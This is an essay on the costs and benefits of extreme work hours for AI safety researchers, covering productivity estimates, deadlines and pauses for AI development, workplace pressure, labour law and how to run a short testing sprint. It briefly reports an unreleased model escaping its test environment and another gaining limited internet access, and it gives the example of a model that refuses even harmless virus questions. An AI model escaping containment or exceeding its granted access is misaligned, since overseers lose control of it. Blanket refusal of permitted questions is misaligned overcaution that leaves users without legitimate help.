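Rethink Wellbeing, which runs peer-support courses based on cognitive behavioural therapy, says its programme may add four to eight productive hours a week. That is 9% to 18% of a 45-hour week, so the top of the range would nearly match extreme hours without lengthening the week. The courses are free, and researchers can join without their employer's help.

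This claim comes from the provider and is based on earlier participants, most of whom weren't safety researchers. There seems to be no controlled trial of the programme's effect on output. People often seek help when they are doing badly, and some would have recovered anyway, so before-and-after comparisons can overstate a course's effect.

The claim also looks high next to a rough estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, taken from an AI model's answer, that the field loses 6% to 7% of its output to mental health problems, or about three hours a week per person. If that is roughly right, only people struggling more than average could gain eight hours. An institute with more volunteers than places could test the claim by assigning places by lottery and comparing those who got a place with those who didn't after three months.

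### More time before the deadline

If transformative AI is three years away, a one-year delay gives every safety researcher a third more time. Extreme hours with an m of 1.25 give a quarter more output before any burnout. With the best guesses for engineering, including burnout and recovery, three years of extreme hours produce about 13% more than three years at a steady pace. Someone working at a steady pace would gain as much from a delay of about five months.

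A one-year delay would also give the field about 1,100 more years of work, based on an estimated 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. An engineer who works extreme hours for three years adds about 0.4 years. She would contribute as much by raising the chance of a one-year delay by one in 3,000, though she would probably never know whether she had.

Many people inside AI companies now want at least the option of a delay. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July open letter from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei went further in an essay that spoke of "an extra year or two". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower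 pace within nine hours of the essay.

The actual pauses have been much shorter. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

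On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of building it) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research on making later models more capable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

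Six weeks is about 4% of three years, but safety researchers gain that much only if transformative AI arrives a full six weeks later. If a rival builds it first, the date may not move at all. Smaller experiments at Anthropic have continued, which will make up some of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one. The blog's author still believes something was delayed, because Anthropic told investors in October of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

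Anthropic's staff transfers may matter more than the six weeks. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If 100 of the transferred staff become as productive as existing safety engineers, they will add as much work as 500 safety engineers would by moving to extreme hours. They will need training first, and some will work on security rather than research.

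A longer delay would probably need a law. Amodei wants Congress to consider making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after his September essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause because China won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

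Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. A researcher choosing her hours now can give some weight to a long delay but shouldn't plan on one.

### Whether long hours bring the deadline closer

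Long hours at AI companies can also leave safety researchers with less time. Suppose everyone who builds AI moves to extreme hours and progress speeds up by 20%, so that transformative AI arrives in two and a half years instead of three. Safety researchers who also work extreme hours, with an m of 1.2, produce three years' worth of work by then, as much as if everyone had kept a steady pace. The real speed-up would probably be smaller, since progress also depends on chips, but it would still offset part of what safety researchers gain by working longer hours.

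Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what he sees as a race. The usual reply is that safety staff can't set the industry's pace. That is a good reply for someone who tests models for dangerous abilities. If she goes home at six, the people training the next model will keep working, so her hours hardly affect when transformative AI arrives.

The case for working extra hours is weaker for someone whose safety work also improves the product. Hallucination, one of the ten problems in Chen and colleagues' study, bothers customers as well as safety researchers, so fixing it gives a company a more useful model to sell. If an engineer's extra hours over three years brought transformative AI forward by three hours, the field would lose as much work as she had added.

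Suppose AI progress depended equally on the output of 1,000 people, an invented number. If one of them produced 13% more for three years, transformative AI would arrive about three and a half hours sooner. If a safety engineer in that position spent a fifth of her time improving the product, that work would cancel a little over a quarter of what the rest of her extra work added. She would still have a reason to work the extra hours, but a colleague who worked only on capabilities would not have that reason.

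The executives who decide when training starts have some control over the pace of AI development. If a six-week delay at one company delayed transformative AI by six weeks, the field would gain about 125 years of work, compared with about 38 if the same company had 100 safety engineers and asked them all to work extreme hours for three years.

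## Asking for long hours, and running a sprint

An engineer whose director asks her to work 60 hours a week has to consider how refusing could hurt her, which she wouldn't have to do if she had chosen the hours herself. The director may be willing to accept a no, but the engineer can't be sure, because the director also decides whether she gets promoted.

### How a request becomes pressure

In most jobs, someone who turns down overtime loses some money and perhaps some goodwill. In AI safety, a leader can sincerely say that the work may help prevent human extinction. An engineer who wants to keep her Saturdays may then feel that she is putting them ahead of everyone's lives. The same reasoning applies to a seventieth hour as much as a sixtieth, so she never reaches a point where she has done enough. A leader can reduce this pressure by explaining what the extra hours would achieve, such as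 four more tests before a release, without mentioning extinction, since the staff already know what the organisation is for.

Refusing long hours is harder when work overlaps with the rest of life. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one person described advising a friend who was starting a job at an existential risk organisation. It was ambitious and fast-moving, had short AI timelines, and wasn't trying to protect its staff from burnout, so the friend would have to decide how much to guard against it. The writer also warned that work, housing, dating and friendship are closely connected for many people in this field. They suggested that someone who has had bitter breakups or fallen out with housemates should probably keep these more separate, especially as a person they barely know today could be in their management chain in six months.

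An engineer who shares a house with two colleagues can't turn down her director's request for long hours without their noticing. If she loses the job, she may also lose much of her social life. She can therefore feel pressure to agree even if nobody threatens her.

One reader replied that an organisation was probably making a mistake if it made no effort to prevent burnout, which is common and damaging. The writer answered that the organisation did make some effort, but that preventing burnout would often come second when it competed with other priorities, such as a manager's time. Candidates can find out how an employer handles this by asking what happened to the last person who cut their hours.

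Leaders also create pressure by working long hours themselves. A manager on the same forum noticed that people find it hard to believe "take the time off you need" from someone who seems to work constantly. Her organisation doesn't set salaries by hours, but she acknowledged that someone who can work long hours productively will probably perform better and may be promoted sooner. She had also seen people earn promotions after cutting back, because their judgement improved. But if promotions go to whoever produces most this year, staff have a reason to agree to long hours even if their manager encourages them to rest.

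In his memo about 60-hour weeks, Sergey Brin also recommended being in the office at least every weekday, according to Ma. A junior engineer would find it hard to treat a co-founder's recommendation as optional.

### Who can't say yes

Long hours exclude some people, even if everyone else agrees to them freely. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former employee's account of his year there, describes how a team built the company's coding agent, Codex, in seven weeks in 2025. He came back early from paternity leave to join the team. Most nights he was up until 11 or midnight, then woke with his newborn at 5:30 and went back to the office at 7. He also worked most weekends. He thanks Leah for taking on most of the childcare. A single parent couldn't have kept that schedule, and neither could two parents who both worked on Codex.

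People with a chronic illness may do excellent work for 40 hours a week but become ill if they work 55. Some people struggle to reach 40, as a forum commenter told the manager. Others look after an elderly parent, or have a disability that makes ordinary tasks take longer.

An organisation may lose more than it gains by excluding people who can't work extreme hours. Suppose four people qualify for a senior post, and the best would produce 30% more than any of the others. Two of the four can't work 60 hours a week, so there is an even chance that the best candidate is one of them. If the organisation requires those hours, it gets 11% more from whomever it hires, using the earlier estimate for engineering. On average, it gets 1.28 times an ordinary candidate's output at a steady pace, compared with 1.30 times if it hires the best candidate at that pace.

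The loss would be much smaller for a junior post with 100 good applicants, because several of them would be nearly as good as the best. But the safety field is short of experienced people, who are also more likely to have children or ageing parents. The software entrepreneur Andrew Filev recalls in *My $2.25 billion exit taught me that Silicon Valley’s obsession with 100-hour* (2025) that he ran his first business at 18 while holding a full-time job and studying for a degree. He couldn't do that now, in his 40s with children, but he thinks his experience more than makes up for the difference in hours. If he is right, employers who select for long hours may be turning away the people whose time is worth most.

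### The case for letting people choose

Corporate lawyers and trainee doctors work long hours for years, and few people think their employers should forbid it. A researcher who believes that AI could kill her family within five years arguably has a better reason to work those hours than a lawyer who wants to become a partner. An employer who forbids them for her own good is treating her as less able to run her life than other adults.

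On this view, leaders should be candid about what a job demands. Filev thinks it is fine for some companies to push hard, and wishes employment policies let them be more open about it. The harm comes when a company advertises work–life balance while expecting 80-hour weeks, or when candidates exaggerate how hard they will work in interviews. An advert could say that the team works 60 hours a week for three weeks before each major release, up to three times a year, and 45 hours a week otherwise. A parent could then decide whether to apply, which she can't do from a phrase like "fast-paced environment".

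Being candid about the hours keeps people from being deceived, but it does less to relieve the pressure to agree. Entry-level safety jobs are scarce, so a newcomer may accept terms she doubts she can keep. She also can't know in advance how she will feel after two months on those terms. People should be free to choose long hours, but a leader who wants genuine agreement has to make it safe to refuse. That means asking people one at a time, not in a team meeting where others have already said yes, letting them change their minds later, and keeping their answers out of performance reviews. If everyone always agrees, the leader should suspect that people don't feel free to refuse.

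### What the law allows

UK law already contains most of these protections. Workers can't work more than 48 hours a week on average, usually over 17 weeks, unless they opt out or have an exempt job. *The 48-hour weekly maximum*, from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, explains that a worker can exceed 48 hours in one week if she works less in others. This leaves room for a short sprint. Someone who normally works 40 hours could work 60 for six of the 17 weeks and average about 47, but a seventh 60-hour week would put her average over the limit.

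Longer periods need a voluntary, written opt-out. An employer can't sack workers or treat them unfairly for refusing, according to the government's *Maximum weekly working hours*. Workers who opt out can cancel with seven days' notice, or up to three months' if the agreement requires it. Acas counts being overlooked for promotion as unfair treatment. But if a role requires an opt-out, an employer can turn down an applicant who refuses, according to the legal-services firm Rocket Lawyer.

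Workers who opt out of the 48-hour limit still have a right to daily and weekly rest. Their employer also can't require hours so long that they create a foreseeable risk to anyone's health, according to Working Families' *Working Time Regulations*. The limit doesn't apply to some people who control their own hours and whose working time nobody measures. That exemption may cover some researchers in ordinary weeks, but it fits poorly when a manager has set a sprint schedule.

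The European Union's directive also limits the average work week to 48 hours, normally measured over no more than four months. Workers must get 11 consecutive hours of rest each day and another 24 consecutive hours each week, according to EUR-Lex's *Organisation of working time*. Countries may let individuals opt out of the 48-hour limit, but only with "explicit, free and informed advance consent". The European Commission's *Report on the implementation by Member States of Directive 2003/88/EC* (2023) counted 15 countries that allowed this. Only Bulgaria, Estonia, Cyprus and Malta did so in every sector. Germany and France restricted the opt-out to jobs with a lot of on-call time, such as health care, so an AI institute in Berlin or Paris probably can't use it. Countries can also exempt senior managers and people who set their own hours.

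In the United States, most employees must get at least one and a half times their normal pay for hours above 40 a week. Many salaried professionals are exempt, including software engineers and people whose work requires advanced scientific knowledge (US Department of Labor, 2019). They generally have to earn at least $684 a week and do work that meets the official tests. A 2024 rule raised the salary threshold, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that November, and the Department went back to $684. So for most AI researchers, the employer pays nothing extra for a sixtieth hour. A job title doesn't determine whether someone is exempt, so an assistant called a "researcher" who mostly does routine tasks may have a right to overtime pay. States can set stricter rules.

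China's 2021 ruling on the 996 schedule was a set of ten example cases that the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry published together. In one of them, a company fired a delivery worker for refusing to work 996 and had to pay him 8,000 yuan, about $1,233, according to Quartz. Lower courts must look up such cases and give them considerable weight, but the cases aren't binding and were unlikely to end overwork in Chinese companies, according to the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021).

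### How long a sprint can last

The most specific estimate of how long a team can keep up extreme hours comes from construction. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, concluded that a crew working 60 or more hours a week for longer than about two months would finish later than the same crew working 40. This means the crew's weekly output would eventually fall below its 40-hour level and stay there long enough to cancel the early gains. The munitions factories did much better, with output at 60 hours still well above output at 45.

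Overtime may reduce productivity mainly through disruptions rather than physical fatigue. *Scheduled Overtime and Labor Productivity* found that disruptions became more frequent as crews worked more days a week. It attributes the lost efficiency to materials, tools, equipment and information not arriving any faster when crews worked longer. *Impact of Extended Overtime on Construction Labor Productivity* (2005) also found that productivity fell as weekly hours rose or projects went on longer. Its data were self-reported, from questionnaires about 88 American projects.

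A research team can run into the same problem. If six evaluators work until eight but the company that built the model closes its support desk at five, they won't get answers to their evening questions until the next day. Before asking for long hours, a leader should check that computing time, access to the model and people to review results will be available during the extra hours.

Nobody seems to have measured how long researchers can sprint. Until somebody does, two months is a sensible upper limit, and three or four weeks is safer. When British factories moved to very long workweeks in 1940, output began to drop after a few weeks.

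The evidence for keeping one day off a week during the sprint is better. Sunday work lowered the munitions workers' output in every version of the analysis, according to soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*

How much rest people need afterwards is less clear, but the sleep experiments and Pencavel's work on recovery suggest that an ordinary weekend is too short. A simple rule is to give people an hour off for every extra hour worked, as soon as the sprint ends. The EU's top court has taken a similar approach, holding that employers should make up missed rest immediately, although several countries allow delays of up to six months.

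### OpenAI's week off

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI gave its staff a week off after many had reportedly worked 80-hour weeks for months. Executives kept working, according to Firstpost. Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers at the time, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering $100 million bonuses. TechRepublic's *‘Not Sitting Idly By’* reported that OpenAI warned employees that Meta might use the break to approach them and speed up negotiations.

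Gizmodo called the break a strategic retreat in a war for talent, not a wellness measure. It could have been both, since exhausted people are easier for rivals to recruit. Closing the whole company also means that nobody comes back to a week of messages from colleagues who kept working.

But the break came after months of long hours, and staff don't seem to have known about it when those months began. A week off in July does little for someone who is exhausted in April and doesn't know it's coming. It also doesn't reduce the workload that made it necessary. Hieu Pham, the researcher who later left for Vietnam, spent a little over seven months at OpenAI and was still there in February 2026, so he probably arrived around the time of the break or after it. In his farewell post, he wrote that "the intensive work came with a price" and that he was burnt out, according to Hindustan Times' *‘I am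 burnt out’*. The post makes overwork a more likely cause in his case than his remarks about the threat from AI suggested, though he had also worked at xAI and didn't say which job burnt him out.

No published data show whether the week off improved anyone's work. It is mainly useful to leaders as an example of rest that came too late.

### Setting up a sprint

A sprint makes sense before an event that will make the work much less valuable, such as a model's release or a vote on a law. The work also has to be able to affect the outcome. If a company will release its model regardless of the test results, the team might as well work at a steady pace and finish the tests a month later. The researcher should also know the date of the event, because otherwise they can't time the sprint to come just before it.

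The task should be well understood, which the team can check by listing tests, estimating how long each will take and agreeing on what counts as finished. The Codex sprint suited long hours partly because the team had about 17 people, most of them senior, and nobody needed much direction. Its former member thinks the sprint would have failed with a different group. People write fewer accounts of failed sprints, so Codex is weak evidence that seven weeks is a safe length.

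The leader should ask each person to agree before the sprint starts. Acas advises employers to explain why the extra hours are necessary, give as much notice as possible, and set out how staff will get enough rest. The request should also include an end date, when everyone goes back to normal hours even if the release has slipped.

Sleep needs a fixed rule, because people who are short of it are poor judges of how well they are working. For example, everyone could stop work at 8 p.m. and send no messages until 9 a.m. If a run fails overnight, nobody fixes it until then. The night before Codex launched, five people stayed up until 4 a.m. and were back in the office for an announcement at 8. It worked out for them, but a safety team should be more careful the night before its report is due, because a tired person could approve a wrong result.

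One person other than the team's leader should have the power to stop the sprint without asking permission, because the leader has promised results and will be tempted to ask for three more days. The head of another team is a better choice, if the release doesn't affect how the organisation judges that person's work.

Finally, the leader should schedule recovery time before the first long day, or the next urgent project will take up that time. Some people will have to rest while others cover for them, and teams can practise this. Some software companies make engineers take holidays partly to check that their colleagues can manage without them.

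Sprints can also come too often for a team to recover between them. A company that releases a model every two months could ask its testers for a three-week sprint each time, which adds up to 18 weeks of extreme hours a year. Tight testing schedules before releases were one reported cause of the stress leave at the UK AI Security Institute. Filev calls building a business "a marathon of sprints" and compares it to hockey, where the ability to repeat sprints predicts a player's performance better than the speed of a single one.

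### Warning signs and when to stop

People rarely decide to stop in the middle of a sprint, so the team should agree in advance on what would end it. The thresholds below are judgements, not research findings, and a team should adjust them to its own work.

| Warning sign | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| More errors | Someone on normal hours rechecks 20 finished items every three days | At four times the usual number, everyone takes the next day off |
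| Work redone | Each person logs the hours they spend repeating work | If this rises by nine hours a week per person, end the sprint |
| Nobody changes their mind | Every Friday, each person names something they now think differently about | After two Fridays without an answer, stop for half a day and review the plan |
| Poor sleep | Each person logs their hours in bed | After three nights under seven hours in a week, that person returns to normal hours |
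| End date moves | Compare it with the date in the original request | A first move needs fresh agreement from everyone, and a second ends the sprint |

The threshold for errors is high because small samples vary a lot. If one item in 20 is normally wrong, then even when nothing has changed, a sample of 20 will contain two or more errors about a quarter of the time, but four or more errors less than 2% of the time.

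If m is 1.2, the longer week gains about nine hours, so a person who spends nine more hours than usual redoing work has gained roughly nothing. The team should log the hours spent redoing work for a week or two before the sprint, so that it has a baseline.

Someone running a fixed list of tests can normally go a few days without changing her mind. If she goes several weeks, that suggests she no longer has time to ask whether the tests measure the right thing. With more time, she might notice, for example, that a model refuses every question about viruses, even harmless ones, so its good safety score means little. If nobody on the team has raised a doubt like this for weeks, they may have stopped looking for problems with the tests.

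Sleep records should go to the person who can stop the sprint rather than the leader, since staff may not want the leader to know how badly they are sleeping. The threshold is also lenient, because people's performance declined in one sleep experiment when they spent seven hours in bed.

A release date often moves once for good reasons. If it moves again, the team can no longer rely on the end date, and the sprint has become a period of extreme hours with no agreed limit.

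### A three-week example

Suppose six evaluators on a team each normally work 45 hours a week. An AI company has given them access to a new model three weeks before its release and has agreed to delay the release if they find a serious danger. They have a list of established tests but can't finish them all in time working their normal hours.

On a team of six, five people agree to work 60 hours a week, from 9 a.m. to 8 p.m. Monday to Saturday, with an hour off each day for meals. The sixth looks after his father in the evenings, so he keeps to 45 hours and takes over the checking, where being rested helps most. The head of another team can stop the sprint at any time.

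| Week | What happens | Team's hours | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the most important tests first | 345 | +75 |
| 2 | Run the rest, and on Friday drop the least important if time is short | 345 | +75 |
| 3 | Start no new tests after Wednesday, then check the results and write the report | 345 | +75 |
| 4 | Three of the five take the week off | 135 | −135 |
| 5 | The other two take the week off | 180 | −90 |

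Each of the five works 45 extra hours and gets them back as one normal week off. They take that week in two groups so that someone who knows the tests can answer questions after the release. Their average over 17 weeks would also be legal in the UK without an opt-out, since it would be 47.6 hours even if the week off didn't count.

Before the release, the team works 225 extra hours. If m is 1.2, these produce the same output as 135 ordinary hours, or three weeks of one person's work. Afterwards, the team works 225 fewer ordinary hours. The sprint therefore gets more done before the release, but over the full five weeks the team loses 90 ordinary hours of work compared with a steady pace.

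The sprint is therefore worthwhile only if an hour of testing before the release is worth at least 1.7 times as much as an hour afterwards. That seems likely here, because the company might still delay the release if the team finds a danger in time. The required ratio would rise to 3.3 if m were 1.1 and fall to 1.1 if m were 1.3. A team that mostly waits for computing time would have a low m, so it should probably not sprint.

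At the best-guess rates, the three weeks also add about a 3% chance that one of the five burns out. That estimate is probably too high for a first sprint, since symptoms tend to build over many months, and too low for a third sprint in a year.

Before asking anyone to work 60 hours, the director should find out whether another team can lend two engineers. When the Codex team needed help to meet its launch date, it asked ChatGPT's engineering managers and had two experienced people the next day. If two borrowed engineers worked normal weeks at half their usual speed while they learned the tests, they would do 135 hours' worth of work in three weeks, as much as the whole sprint would add, and everyone could go home at six. Their own team would lose 270 hours of work, and the evaluators would have to spend some time training them.
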